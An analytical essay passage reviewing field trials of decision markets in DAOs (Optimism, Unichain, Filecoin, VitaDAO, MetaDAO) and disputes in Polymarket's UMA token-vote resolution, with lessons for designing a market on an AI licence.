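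Abramowicz's evaluators, by contrast, can consider what an official measure leaves out. Which proposal is better therefore depends on whether people are worse at choosing a measure or at judging a policy in hindsight. For economic policy, Hanson seems to have the stronger case, since GDP is a decent starting point and hindsight about the economy is often poor. For AI safety, the choice is much closer. A sensible evaluator could allow for the extra reporting that a licence brings, but she would also have to estimate how many incidents there would have been without the licence, and she could not check that estimate against any record.

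## Field trials: markets that allocated money in DAOs

Most of these designs have never been tried, but since 2023 some decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which manage shared funds through rules run on a blockchain, have used decision markets to allocate real money. Their decisions mostly concern grants and token sales, and are small compared with an AI licence. Some trials paid traders according to an outside figure, which somebody had to look up and apply. MetaDAO, the first to run such markets at scale, instead uses the price of an organisation's own token, so nobody has to rule on how a decision turned out.

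### Optimism's grants contest

Optimism is a blockchain network built on Ethereum that shares its software with a group of related networks called the Superchain. In March 2025, Optimism opened a market to help decide which projects should receive grants. The outcome metric was growth in total value locked (TVL), the value of assets deposited in a blockchain service such as a lender or an exchange. Traders forecast how much each project's TVL on the Superchain would grow over 84 days if the project received 100,000 OP, Optimism's token. The five projects with the highest forecasts won grants. Optimism's Grants Council, which normally makes these decisions, separately ranked the same 22 projects so the organisers could compare the two methods.

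Traders bet play tokens, not real money, and the best forecasters would win some OP. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 people took part, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots, or about nine in ten sign-ups. Most of the traders were new to Optimism's governance and started with 50 play tokens each, while people with a record there got more. Optimism explained before the launch that it was using past involvement to imitate a real market, where traders would stake different amounts depending on their knowledge and conviction.

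The market and the council agreed on two projects, Rocket Pool and SuperForm. The market's five choices gained about $32.5 million more TVL than the council's. Most of that difference came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. Picking five of the 22 projects at random would have included Balancer & Beets 23% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that the traders knew more than the council. The market also picked the worst performer among the projects either side selected.

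The council may not have been a fair comparison. One commenter on the results, who had voted in the council's ranking, said that members had received little more than names on a spreadsheet, and admitted to leaving some votes blank. The commenter thought a random selection would have been a better control group. The organisers replied that they had advised the council to run its usual process, and that any departure was the council's choice. Even if that is true, the market beat a council that had put in less work than usual.

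The forecasts were far too high. The forecasts for the five winners add up to about $239 million of growth, while the same commenter put the actual gain at about $31 million. Optimism suggests several reasons. Traders lost no real money by exaggerating, and a project's supporters could help it win a grant by pushing up its forecast. Traders may also have anchored on the 50 million play tokens that the markets started with.

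Only the order of the forecasts mattered, so an error shared by every project wouldn't have affected the choice. But the fifth-place forecast was only $3.8 million above the tenth, while the forecasts for the winners were off by about $42 million on average. Traders who were wrong by that much probably couldn't reliably tell the fifth-best project from the tenth.

### A clear metric that people misread

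Traders ranked Rocket Pool first, forecasting $59 million in growth. The project had no total value locked (TVL) on the Superchain when the contest began or when it ended.

Rocket Pool lets people pool their ether, Ethereum's currency, to earn rewards for helping to run the network. In return they get a token called rETH, which they can use elsewhere. Rocket Pool wanted to encourage people to use rETH on the Superchain. But if someone deposits rETH with a lending service there, the deposit counts towards the lender's TVL and not Rocket Pool's. Optimism thinks people confused the two TVLs. The council seems to have made the same mistake, since it ranked Rocket Pool second.

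The definition was precise. Butter, the company that ran the markets, displayed it on its site: the change in a project's seven-day average TVL between 20 March and 12 June 2025, in US dollars, on eleven named networks, as reported by the data site DefiLlama. An adjudicator could apply it in minutes and would get zero for Rocket Pool every time. Such wording prevents arguments about the result, but traders may still bet without reading it.

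The grant might have worked. If it had persuaded people to deposit $10 million of rETH with lenders on the Superchain, the Superchain would have gained $10 million, as Optimism wanted, but Rocket Pool's score would still have been zero. Someone could have caught this before trading began by asking how each project's success would show up in DefiLlama's figures.

TVL also changes for reasons unrelated to a project's work. If a lender holds 10,000 ether and the price of ether rises from $2,000 to $2,500, its TVL rises by $5 million with no new deposits, while the TVL of a lender that holds only dollar-backed tokens stays the same. The commenter also raised this and asked Optimism to publish the results in euros and ether, pointing out that the dollar had fallen about 10% against the euro since the contest opened. Counting deposits at fixed prices would remove most of this effect. Optimism wants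 a metric that depends less on outside forces next time.

A more basic problem is that the contest had participants predict only how much each project would grow with a grant, not how much it would grow without one. Suppose one project would gain $40 million without a grant and $41 million with it, while another would gain $5 million without and $15 million with. The contest would fund the first, although the grant would add ten times as much growth to the second.

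Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* later assessed what the grants had achieved by comparing projects just above and just below the funding cut-off. The fifth and sixth projects had almost identical forecasts, so which one got the money was nearly a matter of chance. At first the grants seemed to raise TVL. Once the analysts accounted for each project's earlier growth, the effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant. With only five funded projects and 17 unfunded ones, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect, but it suggests that much of the winners' growth would have happened anyway.

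### Real money on Unichain

Butter's next trial used real money. The foundation that supports Uniswap, a blockchain-based exchange, wanted more lending on Unichain, Uniswap's own network. *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols* (Geer, 2025) sets out the rules. From 7 to 11 July 2025, traders used a dollar-backed token to bet on the future TVL of four lending services: Compound, Euler, Morpho and Venus. The service with the highest forecast at the close would receive $100,000, and the bets would settle on 10 August based on actual TVL. All four services had published their plans for the money, which traders could use in making their forecasts.

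Morpho won. *Uniswap Foundation Ecosystem Update* (Walsh, 2025) reports $70,000 of trading and a 30-day average TVL of $207 million for Morpho. It also says Morpho reached $141 million in September, so the figure depends a good deal on the dates and the method, and a contract would have to specify both.

It is hard to learn much from one decision with no comparison group. The foundation also committed $250,000 to incentives for lending through Morpho, so nobody can say how much of the growth came from the market's $100,000. The rule also rewarded the highest expected TVL rather than the largest increase due to the grant, so it favoured whichever service would have been biggest anyway.

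Geer announced a second round for August, with two grants of $400,000 each and settlement in November. Walsh's update doesn't mention it, though trading should have closed by then. It shows that the foundation committed $250,000 to Butter for these markets, more than twice the grant awarded through them. A larger second round would have made that cost easier to justify.

Real money discourages careless forecasts, but it also gives traders a reason to manipulate the metric. TVL is unusually easy to manipulate because people can withdraw their deposits afterwards. A trader who had bet on a high figure for Morpho could have deposited $5 million there until the bets were settled, earning interest in the meantime. The potential profit was small with only $70,000 traded, but a market that controlled a large budget would need protection against this.

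### Betting on what a funding round will decide

Filecoin, a network for storing files, tried a metric that no single trader could easily distort. It runs funding rounds that pay projects for useful work they have already done. Alongside the second round, organisers opened play-money markets for predicting which projects would be among the best-funded 10% and which among the worst-funded 10%. The round's own allocation settled the bets, so there was little to dispute.

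The traders did poorly. *Resolving the Filecoin RetroPGF Round 2 Prediction Markets* reports that the top-10% market gave a clear forecast for only four projects, and two of those forecasts were right. Many prices didn't move even after the results were public, when anyone could have made a guaranteed profit in play money. The rewards probably didn't help, because the organisers split 200 FIL, Filecoin's token, equally among five top traders. Someone who had made 75 units of play money got the same prize as someone who had made over 4,000.

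Better trading wouldn't have fixed the metric, because the markets forecast which projects the round would favour, and the round could have been wrong about which ones were useful. Abramowicz's plan to have traders predict a later panel's opinion has the same weakness. Letting such prices guide the funding would also be risky, because a trader could push up a project's price, get it funded and collect on the bet.

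### A trial without traders

VitaDAO funds research on ageing, and its members vote on proposals with tokens. *Futarchy in decentralized science* (2025) tests whether a decision market would have made the same choices as the members. For ten past proposals, it compares the estimated outcome of approval with that of rejection. In all ten cases, the members had chosen the option with the better estimated outcome.

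Nobody traded anything, so that result is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers chose the estimates themselves afterwards, knowing how the members had voted. For a proposal to fund the company Fission Pharma, they valued success at 1, because the company was set up and financed, and rejection at 0. The members had approved the proposal with only 51.6% in favor, and traders who didn't know the outcome might well have been just as divided.

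The researchers checked their results by changing the rejection estimates by 20%, which has no effect when the estimate is zero, as it was for Fission Pharma. VitaDAO raised $4 million by creating new tokens, and the researchers guessed that it would have raised $0.5 million otherwise. Increasing that guess to $0.6 million changes little. They acknowledge that their study doesn't validate real markets, and that larger changes could reverse some results.

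Their advice on adjudication is more useful. They want each proposal to fix its metric, time period, data source and oracle before trading starts, and they would restart the market if anyone changed the definition. They would also bar proposers from controlling the oracle used to judge their proposals. Optimism followed most of this advice and still funded Rocket Pool, so it would be worth adding a test of whether each option can affect the metric at all.

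### Using the token price instead of a judge

MetaDAO, which launched on the Solana blockchain in November 2023, runs decision markets for itself and for other organisations. Its markets use token prices instead of outcome metrics like TVL, so a proposal passes if traders think it will make the organisation's token worth more. Hanson advises MetaDAO in return for 0.1% of its tokens over two years.

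Neodyme, a security company that audited MetaDAO's code, explains that each proposal has a pass market and a fail market. Suppose a token costs $100, and someone proposes spending the organisation's money on a new product. A trader who thinks the product will make the token worth $110 deposits $100. She receives 100 "pass dollars", which become real dollars only if the proposal passes, and 100 "fail dollars", which become real only if it fails. She spends her pass dollars on one pass token. If the proposal passes, the pass token becomes an ordinary token and her fail dollars become worthless. If it fails, the pass token becomes worthless and she gets her $100 back from the fail dollars, which works like the refund in Hanson's design.

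When trading ends, the program compares each market's average price over the whole trading period. If the pass market's average is higher by a set margin, it carries out the proposal. Averaging weakens last-minute attacks. In a three-day market, someone who pushed the pass price up by 50% for the final hour would raise the average by only about 0.7%.

Nobody has to rule on whether the product succeeded. The trader now owns an ordinary token, which she can keep or sell. The program needs only the prices it has already recorded from its own two markets. This resembles the self-resolving markets of Srinivasan and colleagues, because traders depend on what later buyers will think. But the token also gives its holders a say over the organisation's money, so those buyers have a reason to value it apart from reselling it.

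The price is still a crude measure. *Futarchy in decentralized science* rejects it for young research organisations, because few people trade their tokens and the prices follow the wider crypto market. Comparing a pass price with a fail price cancels some of this movement, but small benefits are hard to detect. If an organisation is worth $10 million, a $50,000 grant that earns back twice its cost adds 0.5% to the token's value. With a required margin of 2%, the proposal would fail even if every trader agreed it was worthwhile.

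An organisation can also use these prices only as advice. GnosisDAO members approved a nine-month pilot, proposed by kas.eth in *GIP-145*, that would show voters the estimated effect of each proposal on the price of the DAO's GNO token. Because the voters would still decide, they might act on information that the traders lack, and conditional prices can then mislead about what a policy causes.

### Ben Hawkins's $250,000

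MetaDAO's best-known test came in early 2024, when a trader named Ben Hawkins proposed to buy $50,000 of its META tokens below the market price. According to Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, he spent $250,000 trying to get the proposal through, much of it on pass tokens. At times he bid as if META would double in value. Other traders sold to him because they thought the tokens would be worth far less than he was paying, and the proposal failed.

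This account comes from Proph3t, a co-founder of MetaDAO, who presents it as proof that the system resists manipulation, and it is some evidence of that. But because the proposal failed, Hawkins should have got back whatever he spent on pass tokens, and the people who sold to him should have got their tokens back. He could have lost money on trades in the fail market, but he probably kept most of the $250,000. A failed attack of this kind can therefore cost the attacker little, and the traders who stop it may earn almost nothing.

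Hawkins's next offer was better designed. *Proposal 8*, by Hawkins and 0xNallok, would have had him pay $100,000 for META at the average price in the pass market or $200 per token, whichever was higher. META was trading at about $696. At an average of $700 he would get 143 tokens, but if he pushed the average up to $1,400 he would get only 71. These terms made it expensive for him to manipulate the price, without anyone having to judge his intentions.

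### MetaDAO's record

The markets were small at first. *The State of Onchain Futarchy* (2025), a report by the crypto investment company Galaxy, counts 62 decisions across nine organisations by early 2025. Since a new version of the software came out in May 2024, traders had exchanged $2.26 million, or roughly $54,000 per decision. The report describes participation in most of these organisations as low.

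Trading later grew. In October 2025, The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* reported that traders had exchanged over $878,800 while rejecting a plan to sell two venture capital firms about $8.6 million of new META for $6 million, a discount of about 30%. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* describes a software change late that year that moves part of the money in a token's ordinary trading pool into its decision markets, so that traders can always find someone to trade with. By October 2026, according to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs.

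These figures show that people use the markets, but they provide little evidence about whether the decisions were good. Nobody can observe what META would have been worth if the venture capital firms had got their discount. Selling tokens cheaply is also the easiest kind of proposal to judge by token price, because existing holders bear the cost and can easily calculate it. A plan to fund five years of research would be much harder to judge this way.

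A dispute in June 2026 shows how much human judgment remained. A project had raised about $969,000 through MetaDAO to build a privacy tool, and investors received a token called ZKFG. The team later built a different product, Zinc, and refunded about $500,000. ZKFG holders then considered a buyout at 15 cents per token.

The first buyout proposal passed its market, but nobody carried it out. Solana Compass' *ZINC Blocks MetaDAO Buyout Proposal as Governance Dispute Heads to Private Talks* explains that the proposal had no arrangement for holding the buyers' money, was unclear about who would get the intellectual property, and contained instructions that the blockchain couldn't execute. Zinc's team opposed a second version, and the two sides began private talks. The market approved a third version on 20 June, after people had negotiated its terms in private. According to Solana Compass' *MetaDAO's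 Futarchy Just Executed Its First Onchain Take-Private as ZKFG-008 Passes* (2026), a group with about 65% of the circulating tokens had joined Zinc's founder in proposing it, and a MetaDAO co-founder had reviewed the text.

The pass token closed at 16.14 cents and the fail token at 15.45 cents, after $647,450 of trading. Holders could redeem each token for 15 cents if the deal went through, so it isn't obvious why anyone would pay 16 cents for the pass token. Buyers may have hoped for some further payment, or supporters of the deal may have pushed up the price to make sure it passed. If the pass token had traded at 15 cents, it would have been below the fail token, and the proposal would have failed by the rule Solana Compass describes. Trading is supposed to correct pricing errors of this size, and traders here had an unusually clear figure to check the price against.

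### Why such markets may need a gatekeeper

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that markets like MetaDAO's are unsafe unless someone decides which proposals may enter. It describes five attacks. In the most interesting one, the attacker offers to do useful work but does it only if other traders put up enough resistance.

Suppose a proposer asks a DAO for $300,000 to arrange a partnership with a digital wallet company. The work would cost her $180,000 and would be worth more than $300,000 to the DAO. A proposal passes if the pass price is at least 2% above the fail price. The fail price is $1.00, so she offers to buy any number of pass tokens at $1.02. If she doesn't do the work, those tokens will be worth $0.99, and she will lose 3 cents on each.

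What she does next depends on how many tokens sceptical traders sell to her:

| Tokens sold to her | Her loss on them if she skips the work | Cost of doing the work | Her cheaper choice | Her profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | $120,000 | $180,000 | Skip the work | $180,000 |
| 10 million | $300,000 | $180,000 | Do the work | $120,000 |

If she does the work, the tokens are worth about $1.02, so she loses nothing on them. The turning point is 6 million tokens, where skipping the work also costs her $180,000. If the proposal fails, she gets a refund on her pass tokens and loses only the cost of submitting it. So she can always try to get paid without doing the work, then do it if skipping it becomes too expensive.

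The attack works because nobody checks whether the contractor has delivered. MetaDAO can pay its traders without anyone judging outcomes, but it may still need someone to decide whether a contractor has earned her money. The obvious fix is to pay her only once the partnership exists, but then someone has to rule on whether it does. The post adds that a court can't help if the proposal's wording lets her choose whether to deliver. In that case, someone has to reject the proposal before trading begins.

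A simpler attack is to ask for money and offer nothing useful. Suppose a consultant proposes that the DAO pay her $1 million for work it doesn't need. The pass token is worth 98 cents, and she has to hold its price at $1.02, so she loses 4 cents on each token she buys. Other traders would have to sell her 25 million tokens before the attack stopped being profitable. Many holders who dislike the proposal won't sell, because they still think the token is a good investment. If traders sell her only 10 million, she loses $400,000 to gain $1 million. Letting people bet against tokens they don't own would bring in more sellers, though they could lose money if they had misjudged the proposal.

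Vague proposals can also deter opponents from trading. In the post's example, a proposer keeps the details of a $750,000 deal secret. A sceptic who sells a million pass tokens would make $26,000 if the deal is bad and lose $60,000 if it is good. Even if she thinks the deal has a 60% chance of being bad, she would lose $8,400 on average, so she stays out. The same could happen with a badly worded AI contract, since the people best placed to correct the price may decide they can't predict the ruling.

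Another attack uses threats. A company asks for $500,000 for services worth $100,000 and threatens to withdraw its existing support if the DAO refuses. The threat lowers the fail price to $0.965, so the pass price must be 2% higher, about $0.984, for the proposal to pass. Overpaying lowers the pass price only to $0.99, so it passes. The traders correctly judge that giving in is better for the DAO than losing the support. A DAO known for always refusing might never receive such threats, but a DAO that uses a market to decide each proposal separately can't commit to refusing.

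The remaining attack leaves important facts unsettled until the market is open, to exploit the difference between what happens alongside a proposal and what the proposal causes. The post proposes making some decisions at random to counter this, as in the schemes discussed earlier. For most of the other attacks, it proposes having reviewers reject vague, threatening or unenforceable proposals. The post acknowledges that reviewers could then approve their own bad proposals and block other people's good ones.

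One commenter replied that traders would punish exploitation much more heavily than the post assumes. If a proposal that takes 2% of a DAO's value can pass, others will probably follow, so the token should fall by more than 2%. The commenter cited someone who asked Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, to hire him at an inflated salary. Hiring him might have cost 1% or 2% of Kleros's value, but the commenter would have traded its token at a 5% to 10% discount if the proposal passed.

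Discounts of that size would make the attack more expensive, but perhaps not enough to prevent it. If traders valued the consultant's pass token at 95 cents instead of 98, she would lose $700,000 by buying 10 million tokens at $1.02, which is still less than the $1 million she would gain. At 90 cents she would lose $1.2 million, and the attack would be unprofitable. The larger discount would probably also persuade more holders to sell.

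The post's author accepted that this effect could protect a DAO, but doubted that one bad proposal's success makes the next more likely to pass, since it might just as well alert defenders. The author also pointed out that some holders value their tokens well above the market price and would keep them despite a 10% discount. Both sides used invented numbers, and neither showed how often traders behave this way.

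MetaDAO can't settle the argument, because it already has a gatekeeper. Its disclosure in Blockworks' *Token Transparency* describes a shared account directed by the company that develops the software. The account's signatories can remove or cancel proposals and change the code. MetaDAO pays the company up to $240,000 a month under a budget that the markets approve, so the company has an interest in some of the proposals it could block. MetaDAO plans to give up these powers eventually. Until then, its record is only evidence about markets where a gatekeeper can intervene, which may be part of why attackers have stayed away.

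### AI policy has no token

A token price can stand in for an outcome because token holders own what the organisation is trying to increase. No asset price does this for the public. A stock market index comes closest, but it measures shareholders' gains. If an AI licence reduced the value of listed companies by $200 billion but prevented $300 billion of harm to people who own few shares, the public as a whole would be $100 billion better off, yet a market that paid on share prices would reject the licence. An AI company could use its own share price to make internal decisions, but the price would reflect little of the harm the company didn't have to pay for.

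A government would therefore need an external metric, as Optimism and Uniswap did, and someone to measure it. Its job would be harder than theirs because AI incidents come to light through reports from companies, and the licence bets would run for two years. Anyone can calculate TVL from public blockchain records, and the bets in the trials were settled within three months. Rocket Pool's mistake could also happen again. If the register lists each incident under the company that used a model, a market on incidents at the company that built the model could settle at zero however much harm the model did.

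The government would also need gatekeepers to check that a proposed law was clear enough to bet on and could be carried out, a check nobody made in time for the first ZKFG buyout. Gatekeepers would be less help against threats. In the post's example, the company making the threat also made the proposal, so reviewers can punish it by rejecting the proposal. But a laboratory that threatened to move abroad if the licence passed would want the licence proposal rejected, so rejecting it would give the laboratory what it wanted.

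## Dispute records: when token holders vote on the outcome

A government that can't rely on a token price needs someone to rule on what happened. Polymarket has the largest record of token holders making such rulings. When traders on its main international platform dispute an outcome, holders of the UMA token vote on it, and there have been thousands of these disputes. The bets and votes are on public blockchains, so journalists and researchers can often check whether voters had bet on the outcome.

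### From a proposal to a vote

Suppose Polymarket had listed the licence contract and the two years were over. According to Polymarket's documentation, someone proposes an outcome, such as fewer than 50 incidents, and posts a bond, typically $750. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to dispute it by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the outcome stands, and the proposer gets her bond back plus a reward.

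After a dispute, someone makes a second proposal, and UMA's token holders vote only if somebody disputes that one too. They debate the evidence for a day or two on Discord, a chat service, and then vote over about 48 hours. The whole process takes four to six days, which is enough time to check a football score but too little to investigate whether an AI model contributed to a death.

According to PolymarketGuide's *What is UMA?*, voters can answer yes, no, unknown or too early. UMA gives them 24 hours to submit a sealed vote and another 24 hours to reveal it. Sealed votes are harder to copy, but voters can still announce theirs on Discord.

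According to UMA's *DVM 2.0*, a guide to the voting system, a ruling requires at least 5 million tokens to take part and 65% of staked tokens to back the same answer. If a vote fails either test, it moves to another round, and after four failures the question can be dropped without an answer.

Anyone who backs the losing answer or doesn't vote loses 0.1% of their stake to the voters on the winning side. The penalty is far smaller than in Liu and colleagues' design, where attackers could lose their entire stake. It also applies to voters who backed the losing answer but were right about the facts.

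### How often traders dispute an outcome

Polymarket says that only 0.21% of its markets triggered a UMA vote over 12 months, according to *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, an investigation for Barron's (Devor, 2026). But *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that more than 1,150 Polymarket markets had gone to arbitration in 2026 by mid-May, more than in all of 2025.

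Both can be right, because Polymarket runs so many markets. Bloomberg counted nearly 2,000 disputed contracts in a year, according to Outlook Money's *How nine crypto wallets influence billion dollar Polymarket disputes*. If those were 0.21% of the total, Polymarket had about 950,000 markets that year.

*Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts 4,334 disputes and 2,123,464 proposals over Polymarket's whole history up to September 2026, or one dispute for every 490 proposals. That is also about 0.2%, but it measures disputes per proposal, while Polymarket's figure measures votes per market.

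The monthly figures don't match as closely. Barron's counted 354 UMA votes on Polymarket questions in March 2026, while Bloomberg counted 230 contracts in April. Some of the gap may come from markets that produce two votes. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), a security review of the software connecting UMA to Polymarket, explains that even a first dispute goes to UMA's voters, but Polymarket ignores their answer and follows a second proposal instead. If someone disputes that proposal too, a second vote decides the market.

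The rate is only 0.2% partly because most bets are easy to judge. More than half of the disputes Liu and colleagues examined were easy too, because they concerned answers proposed too early. For example, a person might propose "No" the day before a deadline because the event now looks impossible. Such a dispute shows that the proposer was hasty, not that anyone disagreed about the facts.

The remaining disputes can involve a lot of money. The 230 contracts that Bloomberg counted in April had more than $1 billion in total trading volume, an average of over $4 million each. A contract on serious AI incidents would probably have a far higher than 0.2% chance of a dispute, because its central term would be vague and laboratories would care about the result. Bets on wars and diplomatic agreements would be a better guide to that chance than the average for all markets.

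### Voters who have placed bets

For the Barron's investigation, Devor took a random sample of 50 markets that UMA votes had resolved over four months. Barron's used an AI coding tool to search public blockchain data for voters who also had bets. In 36 of the 50 markets, it found at least one voter with an active bet on the question. All of these voters chose the answer they had bet on.

This doesn't prove corruption, because a voter who honestly believes that Israel invaded Lebanon would also bet on Yes and then vote Yes. Separating belief from self-interest would require comparing voters who had bets with voters who didn't, on the same questions. If those with bets were much more likely to back answers that turned out to be wrong, that would be strong evidence of corruption. Barron's didn't report such a comparison.

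UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, replied that the votes with a potential conflict "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". A voter can't steal anyone's money without changing the result. But her influence extends beyond her own tokens, because she can also argue for her side on Discord, and other voters have a reason to join whichever side they expect to win.

The Wall Street Journal found conflicts less often when it analysed a year of blockchain data. Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* summarises the analysis. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. At least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and the ten largest wallets held over half the votes in most disputes.

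Chance can't explain the difference between one in five and 36 out of 50. If the true share were one in five, a random sample of 50 markets would contain about ten with a conflict. Conflicts may have become more common during the year, or the two newspapers may have used different methods to match voters with bettors. Both figures are probably too low, since a voter can bet from a wallet that nobody can connect with her.

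In *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*, Cross reports Bloomberg's finding that nine wallets cast about half of all the tokens voted on Polymarket questions over three years. They nearly always voted together and nearly always won. Their agreement could be innocent, because careful voters will agree when a question is easy. But a group with half the votes will usually win even when it is wrong, so its wins aren't evidence of accuracy.

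Some token holders, instead of voting themselves, lend their votes to a pool called UMA.rocks, which has advertised a return of about 21% a year. Domer, a well-known professional trader, says that the pool has become the largest voter and that the people who run it bet on the markets they judge. In 2026 the pool removed a prominent member, known as Scout, over allegations of market manipulation. Scout admitted to regularly voting on markets while holding bets on them, and told the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest".

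Scout is right that few people will read the rules of an obscure bet and search for evidence unless they have money on the answer. Other institutions deal with this by paying people to do the work and forbidding them to bet. Polymarket could pay voters too, but it couldn't enforce a betting ban while they were anonymous. The choice Scout describes therefore results partly from letting anonymous people judge.

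Polymarket replied to Barron's that voters stake tokens and lose some for incorrect votes, which creates "strong financial disincentives". The numbers don't support this. In May 2026 a UMA token was worth about 51 cents, so a voter with a million tokens staked had a stake of $510,000 and would lose $510 for voting with the losing side. If a false ruling would earn her $51,000 from her bets, she would do better to vote falsely even if her vote had only a 1% chance of changing the result.

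She might still hold back for fear that her tokens would lose value. If a scandal cut the price by 10%, she would lose $51,000, as much as she hoped to gain. That risk deters someone with a large holding and a modest bet, but it does little to stop a trader with few tokens and a large bet. Liu and colleagues also object that the loss does not depend on how much a particular false ruling is worth.

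### The minerals deal

The clearest failure came in March 2025, in the $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The two governments had not reached a qualifying agreement, but someone proposed resolving it to Yes. Someone else disputed the proposal, and Polymarket clarified that it was too early to resolve the market. UMA's voters still ruled Yes.

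A single wallet had cast about 25% of the votes, Yellow reports. People who had bet on No lost their money despite being right.

An attack like this can be very profitable. Liu and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy contracts on the losing outcome for almost nothing once the truth is known, then get voters to rule for that outcome. At 5 cents each, for instance, $50,000 buys a million contracts, which pay $1 million after a false ruling.

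The one large holder whom many people accuse of attacking the minerals vote had 25% of the votes. The rules at the time required just over 50% to win, so voters with at least another quarter of the total must also have backed Yes. Some of them may have believed Yes was correct, while others may have seen which way the large holder was voting and wanted to avoid the penalty for losing.

Polymarket accepted that the market had resolved against its own clarification. But it refused to pay refunds, stating that "this wasn't a market failure", according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. In 2024, Polymarket had refunded traders after saying UMA's voters were wrong to rule that Donald Trump's son Barron wasn't involved in launching a digital token. Lambur defended that ruling to DL News as the "least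 bad answer" to an ambiguous question. A trader in 2025 therefore could not reliably predict whether the company would correct a ruling it disagreed with.

### Zelensky's suit

Later in 2025, traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He had dressed in military style since the Russian invasion. At a NATO summit in June he wore a black jacket with matching trousers. Many news organisations called it a suit, but UMA's voters ruled that it wasn't one. The market's trading volume was $237 million, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026).

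Unlike in the minerals case, nobody could point to a missing fact. Everyone had seen the photographs, but people disagreed about what the word meant. More evidence wouldn't have helped, and neither would a larger penalty for voting wrongly, since it wasn't clear which vote was wrong.

The penalty can even make voters less honest about a question like this. *'This Isn't Decentralized,' Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy's Suit Controversy Unfolds* points out that it encourages them to back the answer they expect to win, even if they read the facts differently. A voter who thinks the outfit was a suit but expects No to win avoids a loss by voting No. If enough people reason this way, No can win even though most voters privately disagree with it.

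The voters could have answered "unknown", which pays both sides 50 cents. That might have been the most honest answer, but anyone who had bought the cheaper side would have made a large profit.

Similar disputes continued in 2026. A trader called Garrick Wilhelm bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah wouldn't agree a ceasefire. Israel then made a truce with the Lebanese government, and 87% of the UMA vote was for counting this as a ceasefire with Hezbollah. Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that a market with $345 million in trading stalled in June because an interim agreement with Iran might not meet the contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace. The word "serious" in a contract on AI incidents is at least as open to argument as "suit" or "permanent".

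### Strategy's bitcoin

The third case depended on a date. Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, is a company known for buying bitcoin and rarely selling any. Polymarket offered a bet on whether Strategy would sell any by 31 May 2026. On 1 June, the company disclosed in a filing with the US securities regulator that it had sold 32 bitcoins for $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May.

The market was still open, and the price of Yes rose to 81 cents. One trader, willo2, says he reread the rules, saw that they required only that a sale happen by the deadline, and bought heavily. Polymarket then posted a clarification that a sale confirmed after the deadline didn't count. The price collapsed, and willo2 put his loss at $500,000. Two proposals to resolve the market as No drew disputes, which sent the question to UMA's voters. Cross reports that Yes traded below 1% during the dispute, so traders expected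 the voters to follow the clarification.

The argument for Yes relies on the written rule, under which the contract paid if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin" by the deadline. The company had done so, and the rule didn't require it to announce the sale by then. Willo2 also points out that if only evidence from before the deadline counted, the answer was already No on 31 May, and Polymarket had no reason to keep the market open.

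Polymarket's clarification seems to have changed the "fundamental intent of the question", which its own rules don't allow. The contract listed company information, blockchain data and credible reporting as its sources, and Polymarket said that none of them had confirmed a sale in time. A market needs some limit on how long it waits for evidence, since a company might reveal a sale years later. But that doesn't justify setting the limit at the same minute as the deadline for the sale, after people had placed their bets.

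Polymarket resolved two versions of the bet with later deadlines as Yes based on the same sale, which shows that nobody seriously doubted the sale had happened.

The contract could have prevented this dispute by covering any sale made by 31 May and disclosed by 30 June. The licence contract would also need one deadline for incidents and a later one for reports, because a laboratory may take weeks to discover and report an incident. If the count included only incidents reported before the two years ended, a laboratory could keep the total below 50 by holding back its last few reports.

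### Did the reforms help?

UMA made its first changes in May 2025, two months after the minerals ruling. According to its own record, UMA raised the required agreement from just over 50% to 65%, displayed Polymarket's clarifications in its voting application and warned voters to check claims for themselves. Someone with 25% of the votes now needs another 40% to win, up from just over 25%. That should make capture harder, but whether it would have stopped the minerals ruling depends on how many others would have voted the same way.

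In August 2025, UMA's token holders approved new software that lets Polymarket restrict who can propose outcomes. The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reports that the first list had 37 addresses. They belonged to employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the company behind UMA, and to users who had made more than 20 proposals with over 95% accuracy. Anyone can still dispute a proposal. The main reason given in UMA's *UMIP-189* was that Polymarket could adjust bonds, time limits and proposers more easily. The restriction also addressed the most common problem, which was people proposing answers too early.

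It isn't clear that disputes became rarer. Bloomberg's monthly count of disputed contracts rose from 79 to 230 in the six months to April 2026, after both sets of changes. Polymarket was also growing quickly, so the dispute rate may not have risen. But there is no sign that it fell much either. Polymarket reported a rate of 0.21% for the year to May 2026, close to the 0.2% that Jia and colleagues' figures give for its whole history. A proper test would compare the share of premature proposals before and after August 2025.

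Under the new system, people tend to argue about the answer before anyone proposes it. PolymarketGuide's *What Changed?* warns that voters may then treat a dispute as already settled when it reaches them.

The restrictions on proposers did not address problems with the voters. Barron's and the Wall Street Journal both published their analyses in May 2026, and much of their evidence dates from after the restrictions. The disputes over Strategy and the Iran peace deal came later still.

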